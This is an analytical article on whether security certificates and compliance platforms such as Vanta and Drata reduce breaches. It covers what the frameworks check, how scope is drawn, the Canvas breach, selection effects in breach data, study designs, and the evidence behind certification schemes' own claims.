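# Does automated compliance software reduce security incidents?

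## What do security certificates and compliance software check?

Compliance software collects evidence of an organisation's security measures and helps it obtain certificates from outside auditors. Vendors include Vanta, Drata and Secureframe. A typical buyer is a young software firm whose customers will not hand over their data until they see proof of decent security, usually a standard credential such as SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001. Whether firms with the certificate or the software then suffer fewer hacks and leaks depends first on what the auditors and the software check.

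A *control* is a specific security measure that an organisation says it operates, such as requiring staff to enter a code from their phone as well as a password, or requiring the IT department to close a leaver's accounts within three days. A *framework* is a published list of requirements that an auditor judges controls against. *Certificate* here means any formal statement by an outside party that an organisation meets a framework. The *scope* of a certificate is the systems, locations and dates it covers. An *incident* is any event that harms the security of systems or data, and a *breach* is an incident that exposes data.

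### Five frameworks

The usual certificate for American software companies is SOC 2, though strictly it is an auditor's opinion. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria, and only a licensed accounting firm can issue the report. A report contains the company's description of its own system, management's written assertion that the controls meet the criteria, and the auditor's opinion on both, according to Blanco and Best's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to a statement on the US Department of Labor's website. The auditor judges whether the controls give reasonable assurance that the company met its own service commitments, so the company sets part of the standard it is judged against. Security is the only compulsory subject; Secureframe's *What is a SOC 2 report* lists availability, processing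 integrity, confidentiality and privacy as optional.

SOC 2 reports come in two types. Type I covers the design of the controls at one date. Type II also covers whether they operated over a period, usually six to twelve months according to ERMProtect's *How SOC 2 Audits Safeguard Data and Elevate Customer Confidence*. The auditor's signature is worth looking for, because a document labelled "SOC 2" may not have been audited. In *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, Linford & Co describe opening a supplier's "SOC 2" with a client and finding that the supplier had put it together alone, with a system description and a list of controls but no auditor.

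ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard, focuses more on how an organisation manages security than on any particular measure. It covers how the organisation assesses its risks, chooses controls, trains staff, audits itself and corrects faults. ISO lists 93 controls in an annex, under organisational, people, physical and technological headings. NSF's *ISO/IEC 27001 Information Security Management System* calls the standard "not prescriptive": each organisation works out what information it needs to protect and what the certificate will cover. Two certified firms can therefore run rather different controls.

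Britain's Cyber Essentials has much more concrete requirements. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government body, sets them under five headings: firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access control and malware protection. Many of the assessment questions have a yes-or-no answer, and since late April 2026 some wrong answers have meant automatic failure. IASME, the company that runs the scheme for the NCSC, lists these in *Important Update* (2026). A firm fails if it uses any cloud service without switching on the second login factor where one is offered, or if it takes more than 14 days to install serious security updates.

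At the basic level of Cyber Essentials, the applicant fills in a questionnaire and a director or board member signs a declaration. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor tests a random sample of devices. IASME found that a small number of firms, after learning that the sampled devices lacked updates, had updated only those devices and then passed. Assessors now draw a second random sample at the retest.

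Payment cards and American health care have their own schemes. PCI DSS applies to businesses that handle card data, and those with more transactions face more outside checking. Halo Security's *PCI Compliance Glossary* puts the threshold for a yearly on-site assessment at 6 million Visa or Mastercard transactions a year; merchants with between 1 and 6 million complete a self-assessment questionnaire. Tenable's *PCI DSS v4.0 Overview* explains that merchants also need a quarterly scan of their internet-facing systems.

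HITRUST, whose certificates are used mainly in US health care, offers three levels of certification. The lowest, e1, has 44 controls by the Cloud Security Alliance's count, and the highest, r2, adds requirements based on the organisation's risks. In an r2 letter that IBM has published, HITRUST states that the certificate is valid for two years provided the assessed systems have no reportable breach. After a breach, HITRUST investigates and may revoke the certificate, so a breached organisation can drop out of the certified group.

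| Certificate | Who writes the requirements | Who checks | What they test | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | AICPA | Licensed accounting firm | Design of the controls | At one date |
| SOC 2 Type II | AICPA | Licensed accounting firm | Design and operation of the controls | Over a period of usually 6–12 months, with a new report most years |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission | Certification body | The management system and the controls the organisation has chosen | First audit in two stages, then normally a yearly surveillance audit and a full one every third year |
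| PCI DSS | PCI Security Standards Council | Approved assessor for the largest merchants; most others assess themselves | Protection of card data, including outside scans | Yearly, with quarterly scans |
| HITRUST e1, i1, r2 | HITRUST | Authorised outside assessor; HITRUST issues the certificate | Documented evidence that controls are in place | Yearly for e1 and i1; every two years for r2, with an interim assessment |
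| Cyber Essentials | NCSC | The applicant, with a certification body marking the answers | Five groups of technical controls | Yearly |
| Cyber Essentials Plus | NCSC | Independent assessor | The same controls, by technical tests on sampled devices | Yearly |

### Who draws the boundary

In nearly all of these schemes, the organisation being examined proposes the scope. A company that wants a SOC 2 report sets the boundary of the "system" that the accountants will examine. According to Crowe's *Appropriate PCI Management Scoping Under Version 4.0.1*, PCI DSS requires management to define and document every person, process and technology that touches card data, and management's version has to agree with the assessor's. For a large company, the scope can be a long, specific list. IBM's *ISO 27001* page lists the individual services that the certification covers, and the HITRUST letter lists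 individual data centres, including two in Ashburn, Virginia. A customer who uses a service or data centre that isn't listed learns little from either document.

The NCSC gives applicants less choice over what a certificate covers. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026), the current requirements document, requires every scope to include end-user devices, such as laptops and phones, and any cloud service that hosts the applicant's data. An applicant may still certify just one separately managed part of its organisation if a firewall or similar barrier separates that part from the rest and the applicant justifies the choice to the assessor. IASME now also requires applicants to describe what they left out, but it does not publish those descriptions, so a customer who looks up the certificate sees a detailed account of what is covered and has to infer what is not.

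### Why companies buy certificates

Companies get security certificates mostly because customers demand them. A British firm may need Cyber Essentials to bid for government contracts that involve financial or personal data, and leading UK banks use it to vet their suppliers, according to the government's overview page, *Cyber Essentials scheme*. The same page reports 49,248 certificates in twelve months. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* describes how one of the country's largest wealth managers asked more than 2,800 independent partner businesses to obtain the Plus version. In the United States, a council of security chiefs from health systems, including the Mayo Clinic and the Cleveland Clinic, announced that any moderate-risk supplier must hold HITRUST's i1 certification, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *HITRUST CSF Assessments*.

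Compliance software companies also market their products as a way to win customers. Vanta's marketing piece *Build customer trust and close deals fast* describes security reviews as something that will "come up in every deal". A firm that buys the software to close deals gets what it paid for when the certificate arrives, whether or not its security has improved. Customer pressure may still improve security. If a supplier turns on a second login factor to win a contract, that factor can stop an attacker with a stolen password. But the pressure is strongest on the certificate, because that is what customers can see.

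### Inside a compliance platform

Producing that document by hand means taking screenshots of settings, listing who has access to what, chasing signatures on policies, and doing it all again the next year. A compliance platform automates much of this work, and the vendors' help pages describe the process in enough detail to follow it from start to finish.

The company first connects the platform to the cloud service that runs its product, its staff records, and its *identity provider*, the system that holds employees' accounts and logins. Vanta's *Google Workspace integration guide* describes one such connection, which an administrator sets up in under ten minutes by granting access to the company's Google directory. Every hour, Vanta copies the list of users, their groups and their administrative roles, and records whether each account is active and whether its owner has enrolled in Google's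 second login factor. The connection gives Vanta no access to emails, files or passwords.

The software then runs tests on the copied records. According to Vanta's developer documentation, every test applies a rule to each record of a given type, notes a pass or a fail, combines the results into a single status, and attaches that status to the controls it supports. One rule is that no former employee still has an active Google account. Another, from a Vanta report published by the company Shuttlerock, is that no storage area for logs on Amazon's cloud may be open to the two built-in groups that let in outsiders. These rules check settings, using data that Vanta already holds, and none of the tests involves trying to break in. Vanta describes its built-in rules as usually "the audit floor", and a customer with a stricter policy, such as hardware keys for everyone, has to write its own test.

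Even a simple statement such as "all staff use a second login factor", on a dashboard or in an audit file, can mean somewhat different things at different companies. Vanta's test for Google accounts passes when every user in scope has enrolled in the second factor. To pass Drata's equivalent check, *Test 86*, a company must also *require* the factor at login. Secureframe lets a new Google user pass without enrolling until the company's grace period runs out. Vanta may also report a failure that does not exist when staff log in to Google through a separate provider such as Okta, because it cannot detect a second factor there.

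When a test fails, the platform raises an alert. Drata lists the users without multi-factor authentication and can email them reminders, but according to its documentation, an administrator, not Drata, has to turn it on in the identity provider. Vanta attaches deadlines, which the customer chooses. Vanta's *Test Priorities and SLAs* gives the example of a commitment to remove former employees within three days, with an orange icon while the item is open and a red one once it is overdue.

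Auditors also want written policies, and the platforms supply templates. DeLange explains in *The Policies Page* that Vanta's policy test passes when someone has approved the latest version of a policy and that version has not expired. According to a Vanta help page, the same person can write and approve a policy, and customers who use Google's cloud should correct templates that mention Amazon's. A pass is evidence that an approved policy exists, but the auditor has to find out whether anyone follows it.

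The software stores test results, policies and uploaded files by control, and the auditor works from this evidence. In Vanta, auditors can accept or flag each item, leave comments and request more evidence, but they cannot add or delete controls or change the scope. Customers still provide some evidence manually. For example, when Secureframe cannot read a setting automatically, the customer attaches a screenshot using "Pass with upload", and the test passes.

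Auditors see less test data than the customer does. Vanta's *Auditor Visibility into Test Data* lists what is hidden from them, including any failure that the customer fixed before its own deadline. Hiding these failures is arguably reasonable, because if a control requires closing former employees' accounts within three days, an account closed on day two meets it. But an attacker could still have used that account on day one, and a Type II report based on the auditor's view would not show how often accounts stayed open after employees left.

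A gap in monitoring can also go unnoticed when a connection breaks. Vanta's *Why does my Test count change?* explains that a test may turn "Not Applicable", or disappear from the count, once the software stops receiving the data it needs. An administrator who watches only the percentage of passing tests could miss the change.

The last part is the public page, which Vanta markets as a Trust Center. Prospective customers can use it to read about the company's controls and request its audit reports, often after agreeing to keep them confidential. The company chooses which controls to show, and Vanta's *Managing Your Trust Center* describes a setting that displays only those with the status "OK". The document also describes statistics on how page visits lead to revenue, which fits most customers' reason for buying.

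### A test that passes

A hypothetical company has 50 employees and a contractor that answers its support requests. The contractor keeps copies of customer records on its own server, where its workers log in with only a password. The company connects its Google directory to a compliance platform, which finds a second login factor on all 50 employee accounts and marks the test as passed. The auditor accepts the result. A month later, an attacker logs in to the contractor's server with a password that a support worker had also used on a hacked website, and downloads the records.

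Nothing in the company's certificate was false. The test covered the accounts in its scope, and the server was outside.

Whether another certificate would have caught the problem depends on its rules about third parties. In a SOC 2 examination, management may use the "carve-out method" to exclude the controls of subcontractors that form part of the service. HITRUST allows similar exclusions of service providers at the e1 and i1 levels but not at r2, according to its *Assessment Types*. Under Cyber Essentials, the answer depends on where the company kept the records. If it kept them in a cloud service, that service would be in scope, and the company would automatically fail if the service offered a second authentication factor that was not in use. The contractor's own laptops are out of scope, but the NCSC still holds the company responsible for confirming that devices with access to its data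 are configured correctly.

The same gap can open inside the company's own Google directory if the support workers also have accounts there. Vanta offers a filter that limits monitoring to one group of users, and its guide describes tracking only full-time employees, without contractors, as a common use. People outside the chosen group do not appear in Vanta at all, whereas if the customer marks a resource as out of scope, the auditor still sees its name and the stated reason. An auditor who never compares Vanta's list of people with the full Google directory would have no reason to ask about the missing accounts. That filter would be a mistake for Cyber Essentials, because every account the company owns is in scope, whoever uses it.

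### From a failed test to a prevented incident

For compliance software to reduce incidents, it must find a lapse in a control, someone must fix the lapse, and the control must then work as intended and block attacks that really happen.

The vendors' documentation is good evidence for the first step, but only for what the software can read. People have to do the second step, as Drata's instructions show. The third can fail without anyone noticing, for example when an employee has enrolled in a second factor but the company does not require it at login. The fourth depends on the attackers. In the invented case, the company had a working control on 50 accounts, but the attackers got in through a server that nobody had tested.

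Because every step has to succeed, the effect is a product:

$$\text{share of incidents prevented} = a \times d \times f \times w$$

The share of incidents that compliance software would prevent is *a* × *d* × *f* × *w*. Here *a* is the share of incidents that would come through a lapse in some control the software tests, *d* is the chance that the software finds the lapse in time when nobody else would have, *f* is the chance that someone then fixes it in time, and *w* is the chance that the repaired control stops the attack. With made-up values of 0.3, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the software would prevent about 19% of incidents. Perfect detection (*d* = 1) would raise that to just under 22%. Doubling *a*, by testing the controls that matter to twice as many attacks, would raise it to 39%.

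The figure of 0.9 for *d* is generous, since a competent IT department finds many lapses unaided. The formula also leaves out possible harm, such as staff spending hours on evidence instead of on a more serious weakness. The formula is still useful for assessing vendors' claims. Running a test every hour instead of once a year can raise *d* and perhaps *f*, but it does not change *a*.

The platforms hold records on the first two steps. DeLange's *The Tests Page* describes the history of remediations that Vanta keeps for each test. The company could therefore, in principle, report how many lapses its customers find and how quickly they fix them. The last two steps require data on attacks and incidents, including at companies that never bought the software.

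## Why is it hard to tell whether compliance prevents incidents?

The best way to tell whether compliance prevents incidents would be to certify a random half of a few thousand similar companies and count incidents at all of them for a year or two. In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, Woods and Seymour (2024) gathered 18 studies that link security measures to outcomes at real organisations, and found no randomised trial among them. Most of the evidence comes from breach notices, surveys and insurance claims, and it concerns companies that chose whether and when to get certified.

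Data like that can make a useless certificate look effective. It can also make an effective one look useless, or even harmful.

### A certified company and a very large breach

In April 2026, attackers broke into Canvas, the software that thousands of schools and universities use to run their courses. Its maker, Instructure, says it detected them on 29 April and that a second intrusion followed on 7 May. The attackers got usernames, email addresses, enrolment information and messages, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026), and Instructure paid to have the data returned and destroyed.

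Instructure held several certificates at the time. Less than five months earlier, Instructure (2025) had announced that it had renewed its ISO/IEC 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II reports for a range of products, including Canvas. The announcement also mentioned PCI DSS, but only for systems that handle payments. Instructure also advertises "continuous monitoring" of compliance in its *Trust Center*.

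The auditors may never have examined the part of Instructure's system that failed, so the breach doesn't show that the certificates were worthless. EDUCAUSE's *How Higher Education Is Responding to the Canvas LMS Incident* (2026) reports that Instructure confirmed the attackers had exploited an issue with its Free-For-Teacher accounts. The company has obtained certificates for individual products, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for Impact and SOC 2 for Canvas Catalog (Instructure, 2023). Its 2025 announcement lists Canvas but doesn't mention the free accounts. The full audit report should describe the scope, but such reports are usually confidential. The US Department of Education (2026) had to write to Instructure to ask for its SOC 2 Type II report, "if any", after the breach.

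The cause of the breach matters too. *Ongoing Cybersecurity Incident Involving Canvas Learning Management System* (2026), an alert from the US government's Federal Student Aid office, refers to "the elevated risk posed by any accounts lacking multi-factor authentication". If a missing second login factor did let the attackers in, it was the kind of lapse a compliance platform is built to find, provided someone had connected those accounts to it.

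Even if the auditors had examined the free accounts and passed them, the case would provide little evidence about whether certified companies have fewer breaches, because it leaves out all the certified companies that had none. Instructure also has no obvious uncertified rival to compare it with. BSI's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) shows that D2L, which makes a competing product, holds ISO/IEC 27001 certification for its learning platform and the hosting of customer data. Blackboard's *Trust Center* lists the same certification.

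A longer list of certified victims would have the same defect. If 900 of the 1,000 companies in a market held a certificate that halved the yearly risk of an incident from 10% to 5%, 45 certified companies and 10 uncertified ones would have an incident in a year. Certified companies would make up 82% of the victims, even though the certificate had prevented 45 incidents.

The dossier doesn't give the number of companies, certified and uncertified, that could have had an incident, so it can't be used to calculate incident rates. For SOC 2, that number is hard to get because auditors deliver the reports privately and no complete public register lists the companies that have one. Breach databases don't provide it either, because they only cover companies that had a breach.

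### What breach notices disclose

The count of victims is also incomplete. In the United States, 36 states require organisations to report breaches to a state agency, but only 21 publish the reports, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit that compiles them. Small breaches often fall below a state's reporting threshold.

Even the Canvas breach produced only 15 public filings, in four states, although more than 8,000 institutions use Canvas. Just two of the filings gave a number of people affected, and those two add up to about 18,400. The figure of 275 million that dominates the year's breach statistics is the attackers' claim, which entered the public record through a single listing in Wisconsin. The two totals differ by a factor of about 15,000, so a researcher who ranked companies by breach size could be wrong about this one by that much.

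Organisations also explain less and less often in their notices how breaches happen. In 2020 nearly every organisation gave a clear explanation. According to the *2025 Annual Data Breach Report* by the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American non-profit, the share of notices with one was 55% in 2023, 35% in 2024 and 30% in 2025. The center's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026) reports that only 24% of notices in the first half of 2026 gave details of the attack method, the lowest share it has recorded.

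Privacy Rights Clearinghouse reports a milder version of the same trend. It could not determine the cause of 33.8% of breach events in the first half of 2026, up from 22.6% in 2022. The trend is probably milder here because the Clearinghouse needs only enough information to file a breach under a broad heading such as "hacking". Part of the rise comes from states that publish a summary table without the letter that companies send to victims. But among breaches with a public letter, the share of unknown causes has more than doubled since 2022, so companies must also be explaining less.

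This is a serious loss for research on compliance software. Estimating *a* in the earlier formula (the share of incidents that come through a lapse in a tested control) requires knowing whether the attackers used an unpatched server, a former employee's account or something that no framework covers. A statement such as "An unauthorised party gained access to our network" could describe any of these.

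### What counts as an incident

A survey can reach companies that never file a notice, but its result depends heavily on the question. The British government's yearly survey, DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), gives several answers for the same businesses over the same twelve months:

| What the survey counts | Share of businesses |
|---|---|
| Any breach or attack | 43% |
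| Any cyber crime | 19% |
| Any cyber crime other than phishing | 3% |

Most of the 43% is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to get passwords or money. About half of the affected businesses experienced only phishing. Certification can do little to reduce the number of these messages that arrive, though it may affect what happens after someone clicks. If certification halved non-phishing crime and changed nothing else, the bottom row would drop from 3% to 1.5%, while the top row would fall by at most 1.5 points, to 41.5%. Depending on which measure it used, a study could correctly report either that certification halves incidents or that it makes almost no difference.

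The survey also counts only what businesses noticed and were willing to tell an interviewer. Of the businesses that identified a breach or attack, 40% had reported their most disruptive one to anyone outside the business, so public records would miss many of the rest.

Databases disagree for similar reasons. For the first half of 2026, the Identity Theft Resource Center counted 1,803 compromises and said the year was on course for a record. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counted 1,969 breach events, 10% fewer than in the first half of 2025. One also classified the Canvas breach under technology and the other under education. A study that compares certified and uncertified firms by industry could therefore get different results depending on which database it uses.

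### Careful firms get certified

Even with perfect data, a simple comparison of certified and uncertified firms could mislead, because the two groups differ in other ways. A *selection effect* is a difference that existed before certification but that people mistake for its result.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 careful firms and 1,000 careless ones, 2% of the careful firms and 10% of the careless firms have an incident in a given year. A new certificate changes nobody's security. The careful firms find it easy to get, so 80% of them get it, compared with 20% of the careless firms.

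| Group | Firms | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, careful | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| Certified, careless | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| All certified | 1,000 | 36 | 3.6% |
| Uncertified, careful | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Uncertified, careless | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| All uncertified | 1,000 | 84 | 8.4% |

Suppose certified firms have 57% fewer incidents only because careful firms are more likely to get certified. Among careful firms, and among careless ones, the incident rate is the same with or without the certificate. The seller could still truthfully advertise the 57%, and an insurer could sensibly offer certified firms a discount, since the certificate helps identify careful ones. But a careless firm that bought it to become safer would be wasting its money. The well-known figure of 92% fewer insurance claims among organisations with Cyber Essentials comes from the same kind of comparison, so some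 unknown part of it may be due to selection.

Real data show signs of the same problem. Woods and Seymour cite an industry report in which 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication does not help restore encrypted files. They suggest it is more likely that organisations with multi-factor authentication were better run in general, and so better able to recover.

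Selection can also make a certificate look harmful. In the British survey, 35% of large businesses and 12% of small ones hold Cyber Essentials, while 69% of large businesses and 46% of small ones reported a breach or attack. If we apply those rates to 1,000 large and 1,000 small businesses, and again assume that the certificate has no effect, about 63% of certified businesses would report a breach or attack, against 56% of uncertified ones. Cyber Essentials would appear to attract hackers only because large businesses, which have more to attack, also have more reason to certify.

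*SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a 2021 review by Woods and Böhme, sorted existing studies with a causal model. In the model, harm depends on factors that nobody can observe directly, such as how secure an organisation is, how exposed it is to attack and how much of a threat it faces. Researchers only have indicators of these factors, such as how quickly a firm installs updates. The review showed that simple correlations can produce absurd results, in which firms that spend more on security or install updates get hacked more. Once studies accounted for threat and exposure, security did help explain who got hacked, especially in studies that measured it with several indicators. Whether a firm holds a certificate is only one indicator of its security, and a fairly crude one.

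In that review, Woods and Böhme thought the evidence could not show which security measures reduce harm. Three years later, Woods and Seymour were somewhat more optimistic, mainly because they also included industry reports, which draw on insurance claims and other private records of incidents.

### Buying security after an attack

A security incident can lead a company to get certified. After a ransomware attack, a company has good reason to spend on security, and its customers may insist on a certificate. A survey the following year then counts it as a certified company that had an incident, even though the attack came first.

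Hajizada, Itzhaki and colleagues measured this reaction in *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (2026). They paired each of 102 American organisations that had disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020 with one of similar size in the same industry that had not. For each organisation, they counted how many of five security functions, from identifying risks to recovering from attacks, its products covered. The two groups were almost level in 2018, when the future victims averaged 1.54 functions and the others 1.51. By 2022, the victims averaged 2.42 and the others 1.93.

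In 2018, before the attacks, the organisations that were later attacked had no more security products than the others. By 2022, organisations with more products had suffered more attacks, so someone with only that year's data might conclude that the products don't work. The study counts products, not certificates, but a company can buy a certificate after an attack for the same reasons it would buy a product.

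Better monitoring can also make security look worse when it has improved. Suppose a firm has ten real incidents a year and notices four of them. It then works towards ISO/IEC 27001 certification, turns on proper logging and trains its staff to report anything odd. Real incidents fall to seven a year, but the firm now notices 80% of them, so it records an average of 5.6. Recorded incidents have risen by 40% even though real incidents have fallen by 30%. If the firm had obtained the certificate without changing anything, it would still record four incidents a year and appear safer, despite having more real ones.

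### What better study designs can fix

In a *matched comparison*, researchers pair each certified firm with an uncertified one that is similar in size, industry and other measurable traits. Matching by size would remove the false result about Cyber Essentials above but not the 57% gap, because a careful firm and a careless one can have the same number of employees and sell the same thing. To remove that gap, researchers would need to know how careful each firm was before certification, for example from how fast it installed security updates.

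A *difference-in-differences* study compares how much the incident rate changes in each group. If certified firms go from 6% to 4% while uncertified firms go from 9% to 8%, the estimated effect is the extra fall of one percentage point. Any fixed difference between the groups cancels out, even if no one can measure it. In the careful-and-careless example, the rates would have been 3.6% and 8.4% both before and after certification, so the estimate would correctly be zero.

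Difference-in-differences assumes that, without certification, the certified and uncertified firms would have changed by the same amount. This is wrong if firms certify because of an attack. For example, if 2,000 firms each have a 5% risk of an incident every year, about 100 will have one in the first year. If those 100 all buy a useless certificate, about 5 of them will have another incident in the second year, so their rate will fall from 100% to 5%. Among the other 1,900, the rate will rise from zero to 5%. The method would therefore attribute a fall of 100 percentage points to the certificate. Several years of earlier data would expose the mistake. The method also fails when a firm makes another change in the year it certifies, such as hiring its first head of security.

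An *instrumental variable* is something that pushes some firms into certification for reasons unconnected with their security. A customer's demand might serve. Imagine that one large buyer requires a certificate from all of its 1,000 suppliers, and 80% of them get it, while 30% of 1,000 similar suppliers to other buyers do. The following year, 5% of the first group and 6% of the second have an incident. The researcher divides the difference in incidents by the difference in certification:

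$$\text{effect} = \frac{5\% - 6\%}{80\% - 30\%} = \frac{-1\ \text{point}}{0.5} = -2\ \text{percentage points}$$

We divide because the demand changed the behaviour of only half the suppliers, and that half must account for the whole drop. This deals with both selection and purchases after an attack, since the suppliers didn't choose the demand. But the demand must affect incidents only through the certificate. If the buyer also sent its suppliers free security training, the two-point drop would include the effect of the training. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues found a misleading positive link between precautions and incidents, which became negative when they used an instrument based on a government directive.

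In a *randomised trial*, chance decides who gets certified. A government with enough money to subsidise compliance software for half of its applicants could draw lots and then follow both groups. On average, the groups would start with the same proportions of careful firms and recent victims, and would also match on traits that nobody thought to measure. Some firms that lost the draw would buy the software anyway because their customers demand it, which would shrink the measured difference between the groups.

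Randomisation doesn't solve the monitoring problem, because the software may help the firms that receive it notice more of their incidents. Researchers would need to count incidents that a firm can hardly overlook, such as ransomware that stops its work, or use a measurement that an outsider makes in the same way for every firm.

### How many companies a study needs

Serious incidents are rare, so studies of them have to be large. Take 3% as the yearly rate without certification, which is also the share of British businesses that suffered a cyber crime other than phishing. Suppose certification halves it. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level: the study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size, and only a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none. With two groups of equal size and incident rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of firms needed in each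 is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For 3% and 1.5% this is

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0291 + 0.0148)}{0.015^2} \approx 1{,}530$$

So the study needs about 3,060 firms in total, and its result would depend on roughly 46 incidents in one group and 23 in the other. With 102 firms in each group, as in the ransomware study, we would expect about three incidents in one group and one or two in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

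Halving the risk is also a generous assumption. If certification cut it by a fifth, from 3% to 2.4%, each group would need more than 11,000 firms. Incomplete data would also increase the number of firms needed. If researchers learned of only 40% of incidents in each group, detecting a halving would take about 3,900 firms per group. If certification halved the risk but only half of the firms offered it became certified, and none in the other group did, the study would have to distinguish rates of 3% and 2.25%, which would take about 7,100 firms per group.

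A researcher who collects breach notices one by one can't reach numbers like these. The British government could feasibly do so, since its Cyber Essentials scheme issues tens of thousands of certificates a year, as could a large insurer that records its customers' certificates alongside their claims.

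## What do certification schemes report about their own members?

Organisations certified under Cyber Essentials make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims than uncertified ones, according to a figure the British government often cites. It comes from an insurer that has records of both certificates and claims. HITRUST advertises that 99.62% of the environments it certifies had no reported breach in 2025. The best-known claim about payment cards comes from Verizon, which sells PCI DSS assessments and also investigates card breaches. It has stated that none of the breached firms its investigators examined fully complied with the standard at the time.

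All three organisations that produced these numbers benefit from certification, but they have data that outsiders lack. The last column of this table shows the main problem.

| Claim | Source of the data | Numerator | Denominator | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Essentials: 92% fewer claims | Provider of the free insurance that comes with the certificate | Insurance claims | Certified policyholders | Uncertified policyholders |
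| HITRUST: 99.62% breach-free | HITRUST | Certified environments with no breach known to HITRUST | All certified environments | Surveys of whole organisations |
| PCI DSS: no breached firm fully compliant | Verizon's investigators | Breached firms they judged fully compliant | Breached firms they examined | None |

### Where the 92% comes from

The NCSC (2022) put the figure at 60% for small and medium-sized firms. A year later it was 80%, and in September 2024 IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024) raised it to 92%. The following month Clark, then cyber security minister, said in her speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* that the government had always believed in the scheme and "can now prove" that it works. In May 2025 a minister was still giving the House of Lords the 80% figure, according to Westminster Brief's *Improving Cyber Resilience*.

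Anne W, writing for the NCSC in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, says the 92% comes from the provider of the free insurance. None of these statements gives the number of claims or policies behind the percentage, and the government can't supply them. In *Cybercrime*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Narayan (2025) says the government knows which organisations are certified but not whether they reported an incident, and then cites the 92%. An older answer, republished on the website Parallel Parliament, says the government doesn't hold the number of insurance payouts either.

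The counts matter because a few claims can change the percentage a lot when the comparison group is small. Suppose the insurer covers 10,000 certified firms, 8 of which claim in a year, and 1,000 uncertified ones. If 2 uncertified firms claim, the certified firms have a 60% lower claim rate. If 4 claim, the gap is 80%, and if 10 claim, it is 92%. With these invented numbers, eight extra claims by uncertified firms would account for the whole rise since 2022. The real numbers may be much larger, which would make chance matter less.

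### Who are the uncertified firms?

Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, describes the 80% figure as a comparison with organisations that have the same insurance policy but no certificate. But the free policy only comes with the certificate. To get it, a UK firm must certify its whole organisation, have a turnover under £20 million and opt in. IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance* adds that a firm can't renew the policy without renewing the certificate, so the uncertified firms have presumably bought similar cover separately.

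In IASME's *Interview with Duncan Sutcliffe, Director of Sutcliffe & Co* (2020), the broker who administers the free policy estimated that fewer than 5% of small and medium-sized British firms had cyber insurance. He thought that lawyers, accountants, schools and IT companies were more likely to buy it, because regulators or criminals take more interest in them. Some firms may also buy it after a scare. The comparison group could therefore have more incidents than most uncertified firms.

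The certified firms got their insurance at no extra cost, and some may have forgotten they have it. Others told Pye Tait's interviewers that they already had a larger policy elsewhere. These firms would probably claim on the larger policy, since the free one pays at most £25,000 and IASME warns that a firm can't claim on both. Assured (2025) reports a government finding that even firms that bought their own insurance seldom claim when they could, because they worry about cost.

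So the gap in claims combines a gap in incidents with a gap in how often firms claim after one:

$$\frac{\text{claim rate, certified}}{\text{claim rate, uncertified}} = \frac{\text{incident rate, certified}}{\text{incident rate, uncertified}} \times \frac{\text{share of incidents claimed, certified}}{\text{share of incidents claimed, uncertified}}$$

The left side is 0.08. If certified firms are half as likely to claim after an incident, the ratio of incident rates is 0.16, which means 84% fewer incidents. If they are a fifth as likely to claim, the ratio is 0.4, or 60% fewer. Claiming habits could explain the whole gap only if certified firms were 12.5 times less likely to claim, which is hard to believe. Unless the counts are tiny, certified firms probably have fewer insurable incidents than this comparison group. Nobody can tell from the claims how much of that difference is a selection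 effect.

IASME's best reply is that it has data on outcomes at all, and its *The reality of cyber risk* contrasts Cyber Essentials with other security standards on this point. Comparing holders of the same policy is also sensible, because the same exclusions apply to both groups. The insurer, AIG, has money at stake too. A certified firm with revenue under £10 million can raise its cover from £25,000 to £100,000 for about £306 a year, a price AIG could hardly sustain if such firms claimed often.

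Low insurance prices for certified firms would make sense even if the certificate prevented no incidents. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* reports 92% fewer claims under the heading "92% More resilient", but the claims data don't support that heading.

### An evaluation without incidents

Pye Tait's evaluation came out on the day of Clark's speech. In late 2023, the firm surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. The firm had considered a better design, surveying the same organisations before certification and again at least a year later, but chose to compare the two groups partly because it was quicker.

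Pye Tait also decided not to measure attacks, reasoning that they may be rare and that firms may be reluctant to disclose them. As a result, the evaluation can't compare incident rates, even though it has a comparison group.

The samples were also recruited differently. IASME and the certification bodies passed the survey link to certificate holders, and nobody knows how many received it. Pye Tait reached most of the uncertified group by phone, contacting 8,845 organisations to get 491 responses. It weighted the uncertified answers to match the certified group by size and nation, but couldn't match the groups on anything else, such as how much they already spent on security.

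The results are mostly opinions. Among certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats. Certificate holders were also more worried about a successful attack than uncertified organisations (5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7). Pye Tait takes this as a sign of greater awareness, but worried organisations may be more likely to certify.

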